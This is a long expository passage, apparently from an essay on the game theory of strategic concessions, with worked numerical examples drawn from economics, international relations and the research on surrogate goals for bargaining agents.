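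Suppose a company would lose 2 if a thief emptied its warehouse and 10 if he emptied its laboratory. The warehouse's contents are worth 4 to the thief, and the laboratory's are worth 6. The warehouse is unprotected, while guards at the laboratory stop half of all attempts. The thief expects 4 from the warehouse and 3 from the laboratory, so he robs the warehouse and the company loses 2. If the company accepted a free lock that stopped half of all attempts on the warehouse, the thief would expect only 2 there. He would try the laboratory instead, and the company's expected loss would rise to 5.

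The lock does harm only because the thief and the company value the sites differently. If the thief valued each site as much as the company does, he would expect 5 from the laboratory and 2 from the warehouse, and an open warehouse wouldn't tempt him. A saboteur who wants to hurt the company as much as possible does value the sites this way, so an open target can't distract him as it can a thief.

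Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson also find that the defender does better to make its defences public than to keep them secret, since an attacker can't respond to a gap it doesn't know about. They find that one defender in charge of all the sites does better than separate defenders who each look after their own and ignore the attacks they push onto their neighbours. But the central defender faces an uncomfortable choice if people live or work at the site it leaves open.

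### Staying small

A newcomer to a market can give up room to grow. Judith Gelman and Steven Salop called this judo economics in a 1983 paper of that name because the newcomer uses a larger rival's size against it. A large incumbent that cuts its price to drive out a small newcomer has to give all its customers the lower price.

Suppose customers buy 100 − P units at price P, and neither firm has any costs. Alone, the incumbent would charge 50 and earn 2,500. An entrant now arrives, commits to selling no more than 20 units, and names its price first. The incumbent has two sensible responses:

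- It can tolerate the entrant. If the entrant's 20 units go to the keenest customers, the incumbent faces a demand of 80 − P. It charges 40, sells 40 units and earns 1,600.
- It can undercut the entrant. At a price just below the entrant's price p, it serves the whole market and earns about p × (100 − p).

Undercutting earns the incumbent 1,600 when p is 20 and less when p is lower, so at any price just under 20 the incumbent earns more by tolerating the entrant. The entrant then sells its 20 units and earns about 400.

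If the entrant were twice as large, with 40 units to sell, tolerating it would earn the incumbent only 900. The entrant would have to price just under 10 to be safe, and would again earn about 400. With 60 units, it would have to price near 4 and would earn about 250. The entrant earns the most, about 429, when it has about 29 units to sell. An entrant big enough to serve everyone would have no profitable price that the incumbent would tolerate.

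Staying small works even without a third party to distract the incumbent, because a price war would destroy profit the two firms could otherwise share. The incumbent loses 900 compared with having the market to itself, but it would lose slightly more by fighting.

The strategy fails if the entrant can easily expand. An incumbent that expects the entrant to sell 20 units this year and 60 next year may prefer to fight now. The entrant therefore needs a limit that it can't quietly lift, such as a small factory or a licence for one region.

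Targeted discounts are just as dangerous, because the incumbent's size protects the entrant only when a price cut has to go to every customer. Suppose the incumbent can offer a price just under 20 to the entrant's customers alone and still charge everyone else 40. The entrant then sells nothing, and the incumbent earns roughly 400 more than it would by tolerating the entrant.

### Holding back in a shared market

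When both firms are established, neither can stay small, but one can still hold back by producing less or charging more. Whether its rival also holds back depends on whether their moves are strategic substitutes or complements, terms that Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced in *Multimarket Oligopoly*.

In a simple example, two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and choose how much to produce. The price is 90 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each produces 30, the price is 30, and each earns 900. If one firm instead commits to producing only 24, the price rises, which makes each extra unit more profitable for the rival, so the rival expands to 33. The price is then 33, and the firm that held back earns 792 while the rival earns 1,089.

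Now suppose two firms with similar but not identical products, again with no costs, choose prices instead. Each firm's unit sales equal 60 minus its own price plus 0.8 times the other firm's price. In equilibrium, both charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500. If one firm commits to charging 60, some of its customers move to the rival, which can then raise its own price without losing much business. The rival's best price is now 54. The firm charging 60 sells only about 43 units but earns 2,592, and the rival earns 2,916.

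The conceding firm sells less in both markets. The rival sells more in the first market and raises its price in the second. Both firms gain in the second market because their customers pay more, so restraint between price-setting firms harms a third party.

The firm that held back gains much less than its rival, about 4% compared with 17%. It is also tempted to break its promise, because once the rival charges 54, the firm would earn more at a price of about 52 than at 60. If the rival expects this, it has no reason to charge 54.

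Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole applied the same logic to investment in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (1984). A firm that cuts its own production costs becomes a tougher competitor. If the firms compete on price, the rival responds by cutting its prices, so the firm may do better to invest less and look harmless, which Fudenberg and Tirole call the puppy-dog ploy. If the firms compete on quantity, the rival responds to a tougher firm by producing less, so the firm should invest more.

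They also distinguish between living with a rival and keeping it out. A firm that wants to keep a rival from entering should look tough whether the two would compete on price or on quantity, because an incumbent that looks harmless makes entry more attractive. The puppy-dog ploy is for a firm that has accepted that its rival will stay.

It can be hard to tell which case applies outside textbook markets. It helps to ask what the rival would do with the opportunity that restraint gives it. If an airline gives up landing slots at a crowded airport, its competitor will want them, whereas if it raises its fares, its competitor can raise fares too.

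### Abandoning a market to tie up the rival

*Multimarket Maneuvering in Uncertain Spheres of Influence* (1998), by Rita McGrath, Ming-Jer Chen and Ian MacMillan, describes a concession called a gambit, which a firm can use against a rival it competes with in several markets. The firm withdraws from one market so that the rival will move resources there and away from a market the firm cares about more. The name comes from chess, where a player may sacrifice a pawn for a better position.

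In the General Lotto game, a concession would fail to redirect a rival if there were only two parties. But unlike a prize in that game, a market takes staff, stock and management time to serve.

In the earlier two-party example, B has a budget of 4, A has 8, and the prizes are worth 10, so B expects to win 2.5. Suppose B withdraws from a market worth 2, and A must spend 3 units to serve it. A then has 5 units left for the other prizes, worth 8, and B wins 40% of that value, or 3.2. A gets 2 from the abandoned market and 4.8 from the rest, for a total of 6.8. That is less than the 7.5 A expected before B withdrew, but more than the 6 it would get by ignoring the abandoned market, so A chooses to serve it.

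With these numbers, the gambit works when serving the market takes between 1.6 and 4 units. If it takes less, A has too much left for the other prizes, and B would have done better to stay in the market. If it takes more, A leaves the market empty and uses its full budget on the other prizes.

McGrath, Chen and MacMillan offer a theory of how firms might manoeuvre, but a firm applying it must judge for itself whether its rival's resources are limited. A rival that can borrow or hire will serve the abandoned market without taking resources from its other markets. The firm must also consider that the profits and experience the rival gains there may later make it stronger elsewhere, as with licensing a technology to a rival.

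### Giving a threatener a harmless target

The concessions discussed so far change which prize or market a rival pursues, while a surrogate goal changes what a rival threatens to destroy. The idea comes from research on AI systems that might bargain on people's behalf. Tobias Baumann described it in *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018), and Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a formal theory of such arrangements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021).

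Suppose a company lets an agent handle its negotiations. A criminal demands 30 and threatens to burn down a warehouse worth 50. The agent pays 70% of the time, and otherwise the criminal carries out the threat. The company's expected loss is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 = 36.

The company now instructs the agent to treat the burning of a worthless shed exactly as it would treat the loss of the warehouse. The criminal can threaten the shed instead, and the agent will pay just as often, so the criminal collects as much as before. When the agent doesn't pay, only the shed burns, so the company's expected loss falls to 21. The company has given up its freedom to ignore threats against something it doesn't care about.

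One objection is that this will invite more threats. Suppose burning the warehouse would bring the criminal a long prison sentence, which is as bad for him as losing 80. Threatening to burn it would give him 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 80 = −3 on average, so he doesn't try. Burning a shed brings only a small fine, which costs him 5, so threatening to burn one gives him 19.5 on average. The company would have lost nothing without the surrogate goal, and now it expects to lose 21.

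The surrogate goal can backfire by making threats more frequent, even if the criminal would have made threats anyway. In the first version of the example, the company is worse off if the number of threats rises by more than about 71%.

The company should therefore choose a surrogate that is no easier or safer for the criminal to attack. If burning the shed carried the same sentence as burning the warehouse, he would expect to lose 3 either way and would make neither threat. To avoid becoming an easier victim, the company must also have its agent resist threats to the shed as firmly as threats to the warehouse, and must spend as much on preventing them.

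Oesterheld and Conitzer make this reply precise. They ask when people can give their representatives new instructions that leave nobody worse off, whatever the representatives would have done under the old ones. Their guarantee assumes that if the new instructions create a game with the same strategic structure as the original, the representatives will play it the same way. Threats are then as common as before, and the only change is that a failed negotiation does less damage.

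The reply depends on that assumption, which is plausible for two computer programs whose instructions both sides can inspect. It is much less plausible for a human criminal choosing among many victims who hears that one of them pays to protect a shed. He might also doubt that the agent cares about the shed, and threaten the warehouse to be safe.

### Comparing the forms

The first two options in the table work only if the rival has another opponent. The rest can work without one if the condition listed beside each is met.

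| What the conceder gives up | How it changes the rival's course | Main condition | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prize, to the rival | The conceder's front becomes less attractive than the third party's | The two fronts are almost equally attractive at the start | The conceder gives slightly too little |
| Resources, to the third party, sometimes in exchange for prizes | The third party's front absorbs more of the rival's budget | The rival prefers the third party's front, usually by a wide margin, but still presses the giver | The giver gives too much and becomes the preferred target |
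| Surprise, by announcing a position | The rival must pay a known price for a prize or leave it | The announcer is stronger, the two sides value prizes differently, or the rival has another opponent | A weaker party announces when both sides want the same prizes |
| Protection of a low-value site | The attacker chooses that site over a more valuable one | The attacker and the defender value the sites differently | The defender misjudges what the attacker wants |
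| Room to grow | Fighting costs the incumbent more than tolerating the entrant | The entrant can't easily expand, and a price cut must reach every customer | The incumbent discounts only to the entrant's customers |
| Output or low prices | The rival responds with restraint of its own | The firms' moves are strategic complements, and the restraint is binding | The moves are substitutes, and the rival expands |
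| A market | Serving it ties up the rival's resources | The market is costly to serve but still worth taking | The rival serves it cheaply or finds new resources |
| The freedom to ignore threats to something harmless | The threatener aims at the harmless thing | The threatener believes in the surrogate and finds it no cheaper to attack | Threats become more frequent |

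## Checking whether the concession strengthens the rival

A concession can redirect a rival now but make it stronger later, which the General Lotto results don't account for. In the worked case with three budgets of 1, the conceder gave up 0.21 and ended with 0.99. If the rival could turn that 0.21 into an equal amount of extra budget, it would use about 0.2 against the conceder, who would end with about 0.89, still more than the 0.60 it would have had without conceding. But if the rival later finishes fighting the third party and uses its whole 1.21 against the conceder, the conceder keeps only about 0.41.

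Baliga and Sjöström describe Ethelred's trap, in which paying a rival makes it a bigger threat. This danger is a matter of degree, so the conceder needs to know how much strength each unit of the concession adds and whether the rival will then want to use that strength.

### How one demand leads to the next

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide territory over many rounds. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. War harms both states, and the winner keeps all the territory permanently. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so a state that gives up territory in one round would be less likely to win a war in the next.

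Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 per round, the rival starts with none of it, and fighting reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1. The conceder makes the proposals and offers no more than it must. The rival compares only its payoffs in the current round.

Let the rival's chance of winning a war be 0.3 + 0.5x, where x is the share it already holds. At the start, fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the rival, where 0.1 is its losses from war, so the conceder has to give it 0.2. Holding 0.2 raises its chance to 0.4, and it then demands a total of 0.3. That raises its chance to 0.45 and its demand to 0.35. Each increase is half the one before, so the rival's share settles at 0.4.

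Now let the rival's chance of winning be 0.15 + x, where x is the share it already holds. This rival starts weaker and first demands 0.05. But each concession raises its chance of winning by as much as it raises its share, so its next demand is 0.05 higher. After 17 rounds it holds 0.85 and is certain to win a war. It takes another 0.05 and stops at 0.90, because fighting for the remaining 0.10 would cost it as much as it gained.

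| Round | Rival's share if its chance is 0.3 + 0.5x | Rival's share if its chance is 0.15 + x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.398 | 0.40 |
| 18 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

A rival stops making demands when its share is worth at least as much to it as a war. A concession raises both the rival's share and what it could win by fighting, so the demands stop only if each unit conceded adds less than one unit to the value of fighting.

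The opening demand is a poor guide to which kind of rival the conceder faces. The rival that ends up with almost everything at first asks for a quarter as much as the other, and doesn't overtake it until the eighth round. The conceder could stop this rival by raising its cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2. War would then always be worth 0.05 less to the rival than what it already held, so it would demand nothing.

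If each extra unit of territory adds more than one unit to the rival's chance of winning a war, the outcome depends on how much the rival holds at the start. Suppose that chance is 2x − 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1, where x is the rival's share of the territory. A rival that starts with 0.65 demands 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9. A rival that starts with 0.55 could expect only 0.5 from a war, so the conceder can take back 0.05. The rival's share then falls to 0.4, 0.2 and finally nothing. An initial concession of 0.1 could therefore decide which side loses all or nearly all of its territory.

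Scholars of international relations call this offence dominance. Fearon finds that under defence dominance, where extra territory changes the odds only a little, almost any starting division leads to the same stable balance. Both patterns hold when he changes who makes the proposals, as long as either side can always fight instead of accepting a proposal and the territory keeps moving in one direction.

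### What changes when the rival looks ahead

A rival that expects to gain from later rounds will accept smaller concessions now. Suppose it values each round at 90% of the one before. When its chance of winning is 0.3 + 0.5x, its first demand under Fearon's equation is about 0.05 instead of 0.2. Its share passes 0.4 only in the thirteenth round, then keeps rising to 0.58.

In general, if the rival's chance is a + bx, its cost of fighting is c and it multiplies the value of each later round by δ, its share settles at

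(a − c(1 − δ))/(1 − b)

provided that b is below 1. The patient rival ends up with more because it pays for a war once but would enjoy the winnings in every later round, so the cost deters it less.

When the rival's chance of winning is 0.15 + x, a conceding side that looks ahead gives up 0.014 each round instead of 0.05. It still keeps conceding, but the rival needs 61 rounds instead of 17 to become certain of winning.

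The conceder must also compare conceding with fighting at once. Suppose its own cost of fighting is 0.1 and it is as patient as the rival, so that holding the whole prize forever would be worth 10. In the case where demands settle, the conceder starts with a 70% chance of winning, so an immediate war is worth 7 − 0.1 = 6.9. The series of small concessions leaves it with 7.1, a gain equal to the 0.2 that the two sides would have spent on fighting.

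Against a short-sighted rival, the same conceder should fight. The rival's demands would settle at 0.4, lower than 0.58, but they would arrive much sooner, and the conceder's remaining share would be worth only about 6.4 in total. The short-sighted rival insists on the full value of a war immediately and gives no weight to the concessions it can extract later.

Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine (2009) state in *The slippery slope of concession* that if both sides know the facts and are equally patient, the likely loser can always avoid a wasteful conflict through a series of small concessions. A conceder therefore can't conclude that it should give way just because demands will settle.

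### When a small gift brings a large gain in strength

All of this assumes that a rival's strength grows smoothly with each concession. But gaining a mountain pass, a river crossing or a fortified border can make it suddenly much stronger. Fearon gives the example of the Golan Heights, where a small piece of land could confer a large military advantage.

Suppose the rival holds 0.4 of the territory and would win a war half the time. Fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, and both sides value each round at 90% of the one before. War is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 to each side, while the rival's current share is worth only 4, so the rival will fight unless it gets more. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each side, so both would prefer it to war.

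But if the extra 0.1 of territory includes the pass, the rival's chance of winning a war rises to 80%. From the next round on, war would be worth 7.9 to the rival, leaving at most 2.1 for the conceder. Accepting the even split would be worth only about 2.4 to the conceder, so it would rather fight now. The rival would gain by promising to stop at half, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it had the pass.

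Powell (2006) cites Czechoslovakia's fate in the Munich crisis as an example of bargaining over something that affects future bargaining power. He finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and in wars caused by the advantage of striking first. A side facing this problem could offer a different prize, or ask the rival to give up some strength in exchange, such as the guns that would make the pass dangerous.

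Indivisible prizes cause the same difficulty, since the conceder can't hand over just a small part of an island or a shipyard. Fearon shows that the more the parties value the future, the smaller the indivisible prize that the conceder would rather fight over than give up.

### When the rival's aims are unknown

The calculations so far assume that the conceder knows what the rival wants. In *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, Powell (1996) analyses a declining state that does not know how much a rising state wants, a problem he draws from Britain's position in the 1930s. The declining state prefers to satisfy the rising state's aims if they are limited, but if they are unlimited it prefers to fight early, while it is still comparatively strong.

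Waiting may reveal the rival's aims, but the conceder loses strength in the meantime. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and the conceder would win a war 70% of the time this year and 50% of the time next year. War in either year would reduce its payoff by 0.1. Counting only the final outcome, fighting now is worth 0.6. The rival is demanding 0.2. If that is all it wants, conceding leaves the conceder with 0.8. If the rival wants everything, it returns next year, and the conceder then fights for an expected 0.4.

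Conceding gains 0.2 if the rival's aims are limited and loses 0.2 if they aren't, so it is worthwhile only if limited aims are more likely than not. If the conceder's chance of winning would fall to 30% by next year, the possible loss doubles to 0.4. The conceder would then need to be more than two-thirds confident that the rival will stop.

The conceder learns little from waiting a year if an ambitious rival would keep quiet until it is stronger. If such a rival would soon ask for more, small concessions help, because the conceder learns that the rival is ambitious after giving up 0.05 instead of 0.2.

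The rival can't see how far the conceder would yield, and a stronger rival may take more risks to find out. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser models a party choosing how much to demand under threat of war, and concludes that greater military power leads it to make larger and riskier demands. His example is the Soviet Union, which expected Finland to give way in 1939 and suffered heavy losses in the war that followed Finland's refusal.

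Fearon points to other bargaining models in which stronger parties demand more but weaker parties are correspondingly readier to concede, so the risk of war hardly changes. In those models, a concession that strengthens the rival will still mean giving up more to keep the peace. In Sechser's model, it also raises the risk of war.

### When payment makes a rival less aggressive

A stronger rival isn't always more aggressive. According to Treisman, Hirshleifer (2001) argues in *Appeasement* that payment can work if aggression is an inferior good for the rival, meaning that the rival wants less of it as it gets richer.

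A rival might be less willing to attack as it grows richer, because a poor rival has little to lose. Suppose a band of raiders has a wealth of 1, and its well-being is the square root of its wealth, so each extra unit adds less well-being than the one before. A raid succeeds 40% of the time and adds 8 to their wealth. If it fails, they lose everything. Staying at home gives them a well-being of √1 = 1, while raiding gives them 0.4 × √9 = 1.2 on average, so they raid.

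If a nearby town pays them 1, staying at home gives them √2, or about 1.41, and raiding gives them 0.4 × √10, or about 1.26, so they stay at home. But suppose they spend part of the payment on horses, which raise their chance of success from 40% to 45%. Raiding then gives them about 1.42, so they raid again.

The payment works here because the raiders would lose it if they failed, and because it makes them more comfortable without making them much better at raiding. It would fail with a rival that wants conquest for its own sake and has lacked only the money, because that rival would become more aggressive as it got richer.

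Beviá and Corchón (2009), in *Peace agreements without commitment*, show that paying a rival can prevent war even when the rival cares only about its expected wealth. In their model, one side may transfer resources to the other, and then either may declare war. If there is a war, both sides choose how much to spend on it, and the winner takes whatever is left.

Suppose a rich country has 90 and a poor one has 10. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total war spending, and all war spending is lost. If the poor country attacks, it spends its whole 10, and the rich country does best to spend about 21.6. The poor country wins only 32% of the time, but the winner gets the remaining 68.4, so the poor country expects about 21.6 from a war. That is more than twice what it has, so it attacks. The rich country expects to end up with about 46.8.

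Now suppose the rich country first hands over 15, leaving it with 75 and the poor country with 25. In a war, each would spend 25, and the poor country would have a 50% chance of winning the remaining 50. Its expected payoff would be 25, which it already has, so it no longer gains by attacking. The rich country keeps 75 instead of 46.8.

The gift raises the poor country's chance of winning from 32% to 50% but still removes its reason to attack, because the country now has more to lose and less to take. The rule about demands applies here too. A gift of 15 raises the value of war by less than a quarter of the gift, from 21.6 to 25.

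A gift of 11.6 would not be enough, even though it would bring the poor country up to the 21.6 it originally expected from war. Once it had 21.6, it could expect about 24.9 by fighting. The conceder has to match what war will be worth after the gift, which is more than it was worth before.

Payment fails to prevent war in this model if the two sides are extremely unequal. If the poor country had only 1 out of 100, the rich country would have to give it 24 to keep the peace. That would leave the rich country with 75, while a war would leave it with 81 on average. Beviá and Corchón calculate that a payment can always prevent war if the poorer side has at least 2.9% of the total.

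A concession can also fail if war destroys very little. Suppose the rich country has 80 and the poor one 20, each would recover nearly all its war spending if it won, and the chance of winning depends on the square root of spending. Both sides would spend everything, and the poor country would win a third of the time, so it expects about 33 from war. Only a gift that made the two nearly equal would pacify it, but the rich country would rather fight, because it expects about 67 from war. Beviá and Corchón explain that a recipient in this situation spends whatever it receives on its army.

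Sometimes the poorer side has to make a concession to the richer side to prevent an attack. Suppose the richer side has 60, the poorer side has 40, the richer side's war spending is twice as effective, and 18% of all war spending is lost. The richer side expects to end up with 61.5 if it attacks. If the poorer side gives it 4, its expected result from war rises to 64, but it already has 64 without fighting, so it has no reason to attack. The poorer side keeps 36 instead of the 20.5 it would expect from war. If only 10% of war spending were lost, the poorer side would have to give up 20 to prevent an attack, and it would do better to fight.

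These results apply to a single decisive war with no surprise attacks. Beviá and Corchón extend the model to two rounds and reach similar conclusions, but they don't let either side save resources from the first round for the second. They therefore leave out the rival a conceder has most reason to fear, one that saves a payment and uses it later.

### Steering what the rival builds

A conceder may worry less about the rival's total strength than about one capability. It can try to satisfy the need that would lead the rival to develop that capability. Nancy Gallini analysed a commercial version of this in *Deterrence by Market Sharing* (1984), in which an incumbent licenses its technology to a potential competitor so that the competitor has less reason to develop a better one.

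Suppose an incumbent earns 100 and a rival earns nothing. The rival can spend 20 on research that has a 50% chance of producing a superior technology. If the research succeeds, the rival will earn 60 and the incumbent 30. The rival's expected profit from the research is 0.5 × 60 − 20 = 10, so it does the research, and the incumbent expects to earn 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65.

The incumbent now offers a licence that lets the rival earn 25 and leaves the incumbent with 75. Successful research would raise the rival's earnings only from 25 to 60. Half of that increase is 17.5, less than the 20 the research costs, so the rival takes the licence and drops the project. The incumbent is 10 better off than before. Any licence that earns the rival more than 20 would also lead it to drop the project.

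But the rival may also learn how to improve on the technology by working with it. If that knowledge halves its research cost to 10, the rival will take the licence and do the research as well. The incumbent then expects 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 30 = 52.5, less than it would have earned by refusing to license. To discourage the research, it would have to let the rival earn more than 40, leaving itself less than 60.

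A licence is therefore most likely to delay the rival's own research if the rival can use the product but learns little about how to make it. Selling finished engines is more likely to cause this delay than selling the drawings, and training the rival's engineers is least likely to. The dispute over exporting AI chips to China is partly about the same comparison.

The rival may also start developing its own technology if it doubts that the incumbent will keep supplying it. If it thinks there is an even chance that the incumbent will cancel the licence before it earns anything, the licence is worth only 12.5 to it. Research then has an average gain of 23.75 and a cost of 20, so the rival invests in it as insurance.

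### Checks before making the gift

Before giving anything up, the conceder should ask whether the rival could use it against the conceder, directly or indirectly. A gift of grain, for example, frees money for rifles if the rival would otherwise have bought the grain. The conceder should also count the strength it loses, since giving up a fort leaves it less protected as well as making the rival more secure. The total change in relative strength can then be used in the rule from Fearon's model, which compares how much each unit conceded adds to the rival's holdings with how much it adds to the rival's value of war.

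A concession that the giver can withdraw is safer but less likely to redirect the rival. A possible solution is to make withdrawal depend on the rival's conduct instead of the giver's wishes. For example, a port lease could run for thirty years but end if the tenant brings in warships. This works only for concessions that the giver can physically recover or stop supplying, which rules out a manufacturing method that the rival's engineers have already learned.

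The conceder should also try to split the concession into steps that each depend on the rival's behaviour, which makes it closer to a trade than to a pure concession. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, show that when no outside authority can enforce an agreement, a stream of payments is more effective than a lump sum. They mention medieval cities that bought peace with annual contributions to stronger neighbours.

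Suppose a war would be worth 3 to the rival and would cost the conceder 6. A single payment of 4 doesn't prevent war, because the rival can keep it and still gain 3 by attacking. Payments of 0.4 a year, continued indefinitely, are also worth 4 in total to a rival that values each year's payment at 90% of the previous year's. But the rival loses the remaining payments if it attacks, so it does better to stay peaceful. The conceder does better to keep paying, as long as it believes that stopping would lead to war.

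The payments shouldn't have a known end date. If the schedule ran for twenty years, the remaining payments would be worth less than 3 once only thirteen were left, and the rival would then gain by attacking. Schwarz and Sonin also find that peace may be impossible to sustain when the parties are risk-averse and the payments shift the balance of power, because the weaker side dreads being wiped out and each payment brings that closer.

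Splitting the concession into instalments also gives the conceder a way to respond to small violations. A rival can move a border post by a hundred metres, knowing the conceder won't start a war over it, and then move it again the next month. Withholding one instalment is a small enough penalty for the conceder to use in such cases.

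## Judging what the rival and onlookers will infer

In the worked case with three budgets of 1, the conceder gained 0.39 by giving up 0.21. If another party saw this and also extracted 0.21, the conceder would still be 0.18 ahead. A second imitator would leave it 0.03 worse off than if it had never conceded. The General Lotto results don't account for imitators, because nobody in that game learns anything new from a concession.

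Outside the model, people notice who makes concessions. Treisman quotes Pericles, who warned the Athenians that if they gave in to Sparta's ultimatum, the Spartans would put it down to fear and demand something greater.

### Why one concession might invite others

The economist Reinhard Selten examined this worry in 1978 with a puzzle about a chain store. Suppose a chain has shops in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open. The chain earns 2 in a town it has to itself, breaks even if it shares the town, and loses 1 if it starts a price war. A competitor gains 1 if the chain shares the town, loses 1 in a price war, and gets nothing if it stays out.

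The chain would like to start a price war in the first town to frighten off the other 19 competitors. But in the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share it. The 19th competitor can therefore see that a price war in its own town wouldn't keep the 20th out. The chain has no reason to start one, so the 19th opens too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th, and so on back to the first, so all 20 competitors open and the chain never fights. This is Selten's chain-store paradox, though according to Treisman, Selten understood that real chains fight to deter later competitors.

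In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the puzzle by dropping the assumption that competitors know the chain's payoffs. There may be a small chance that the chain is tough, meaning it enjoys price wars. A weak chain can then fight early on to pass for a tough one, because sharing even one town would show everyone that it is weak.

A very small doubt about whether the chain is weak is enough to keep the early competitors out. With the payoffs above, the last competitor stays out only if it thinks the chain is at least 50% likely to be tough. In the 19th town, a weak chain fights just often enough that anyone who sees it fight will put that chance at exactly 50%. If competitors put the chance at 25% beforehand, they should expect a price war in the 19th town half the time, which is just enough to keep the 19th competitor out. The chance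 needed to keep a competitor out halves with each earlier town, and by the 14th it is below 1%. So if competitors think there is a 1% chance that the chain is tough, the first 14 stay out without a fight.

Now suppose the first competitor opens anyway. If a weak chain shares that town, it avoids a loss of 1 but gives up the 2 it could have earned in each of the next 13 towns. On this account, a concession is harmful because it influences everyone who has yet to decide whether to mount a challenge.

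### When fighting uses up what the defender needs later

In this story, a chain that has fought one price war can fight the next just as easily. Treisman objects that states, and many firms, run short of troops or money. Pericles seems to have seen this too. In the same speech, he urged the Athenians to abandon their countryside to the Spartans without a fight, because their colonies would revolt if Athens had too few soldiers left to suppress them.

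Treisman's model has one defender and two challengers, who decide in turn. The defender could be a central government, and the challengers two regions that each owe it a tax, t. A region can pay or refuse. If it refuses, the government can give in and collect nothing, or fight, which costs each side k. Fighting also recovers the tax if the government is strong, but not if it is weak. Only the government knows whether it is strong, and the regions believe that it is with probability p.

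Let the tax be 1.2, the cost of fighting 1 and the probability that the government is strong 0.6, and suppose at first that fighting doesn't weaken the government. If a weak government would have fought the first region just as a strong one would, the second region learns nothing from that fight about which kind it faces. If the second region refuses to pay, it loses 2.2 against a strong government and nothing against a weak one, which would neither fight it nor collect the tax. Its expected loss from refusing is 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32, so it pays the 1.2.

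A weak government therefore gains by fighting the first region, since it spends 1 and then collects 1.2 from the second. If it didn't fight, the second region would conclude that it was weak and refuse to pay. The first region foresees that either kind of government would fight, so it pays too. This is a simple version of the 1982 argument, and it holds whenever the stake t is between k and kp/(1 − p), here 1 and 1.5. If the stake is lower, even a strong government won't fight. If it is higher, the second region would rather refuse and risk a fight, in case the government is weak, and a weak government will fight only some of the time.

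Now suppose the first fight uses up so many troops that a strong government could collect only half the tax by fighting again. It would get 0.6 at a cost of 1, so it would not fight the second region. The second region knows this, so the first fight leads it to refuse to pay, whichever kind of government it faces.

If the government lets the first region off instead, it keeps its troops. The second region again faces an expected loss of 1.32 from refusing, so it pays.

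| Response to the first region's refusal | Fighting doesn't weaken the government | One fight halves what it can collect in the next |
|---|---|---|
| A strong government fights | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| A strong government gives way | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A weak government fights | 0.2 | −1 |
| A weak government gives way | 0 | 1.2 |

In the right-hand column, both strong and weak governments do better by giving way, so the second region can't tell from a concession which kind it faces. Treisman calls this an appeasement equilibrium. The government still loses the 1.2 that the first region keeps, whereas in the other case both regions paid.

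Write α for the factor by which one fight reduces what a strong government can collect in the next (2 in this example). A deterrence equilibrium, in which either kind of government would fight the first challenger and the second then gives in, requires

αk ≤ t ≤ αkp/(α − p)

An appeasement equilibrium requires t to be at least k and at most the smaller of 2αk and kp/(1 − p). No stake satisfies the first condition if α is greater than 2p. When p is 0.6, this happens if the government loses more in one fight than a sixth of what it could collect in the next.

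When the stake is low, as in the example, only appeasement works, because a weakened government won't fight over it. Appeasement can also be the only option when the stake is high. Suppose the tax is 3 and p is 0.8, with everything else as before. After one fight, the second region would refuse to pay even if it were certain that the government was strong, because a weakened government could take only 1.5 from it. Including the cost of fighting, the region would lose 2.5, which is less than the tax. If the government has kept its troops, the region would lose 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average by refusing, which is more than the tax, so it pays.

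#### What onlookers make of a defender that fights

Some of these equilibria depend on a strange belief. If the tax is again 1.2 and p is 0.6, but a fight weakens the government only slightly (α is 1.1), both a deterrence and an appeasement equilibrium exist. In the appeasement equilibrium, a strong government gives way to the first region because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness. If the second region took it as a sign of strength, which seems more natural, a strong government would fight, because it would get 1.4 by fighting and only 1.2 by giving way.

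Treisman acknowledges this problem and shows that the more natural belief removes appeasement equilibria only when the stake lies between αk and αk/(α − 1). With α at 2 that range disappears, so the two earlier examples are unaffected. His case for appeasement is therefore strongest when fighting exhausts the defender, and weak when the defender can recover before the next challenge.

He also says that the model doesn't suit a monopolist with many small markets, who could afford many price wars, or a defender that gets stronger by fighting, as a conqueror might by seizing mines and factories. The 20-town chain is close to the first case, because it has many competitors watching and can fight each of them cheaply.

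#### Reputation in one kind of dispute

If even a strong defender would give way when the stakes are very low or the costs very high, observers can infer little from such a concession about what the defender will do elsewhere. Treisman applies this to two claims from the 1980s. Ronald Reagan said that American credibility would collapse worldwide if the United States failed to defeat the Sandinistas in Nicaragua. That makes little sense if Nicaragua was a minor interest. Margaret Thatcher's warning that losing the Falklands might prompt challenges in Gibraltar and Belize was more reasonable, because the stakes in those places were similar.

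The next challenger's character matters too. In Treisman's model, if the defender expects that challenger to be aggressive, appeasing the first one is more likely to be the only equilibrium. This may be surprising, since one might expect the defender to fight harder now. But a challenger that hardly minds fighting won't be deterred by a defender worn down by the first fight, so the defender needs to save its strength.

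When the defender can choose how much to demand, it should also demand less of a challenger that would lose little by fighting. With p at 0.6 and the defender's strength intact, a challenger that would lose 1 by fighting will accept a demand of up to 1.5, while one that would lose 0.8 will accept only up to 1.2. Lowering the demand in advance is a concession, and Treisman finds that the defender has to make it even if it has just fought another challenger to look tough. He uses the imperial policies of Britain and Spain to illustrate the choice between saving strength and defending a reputation.

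### When the same rival comes back

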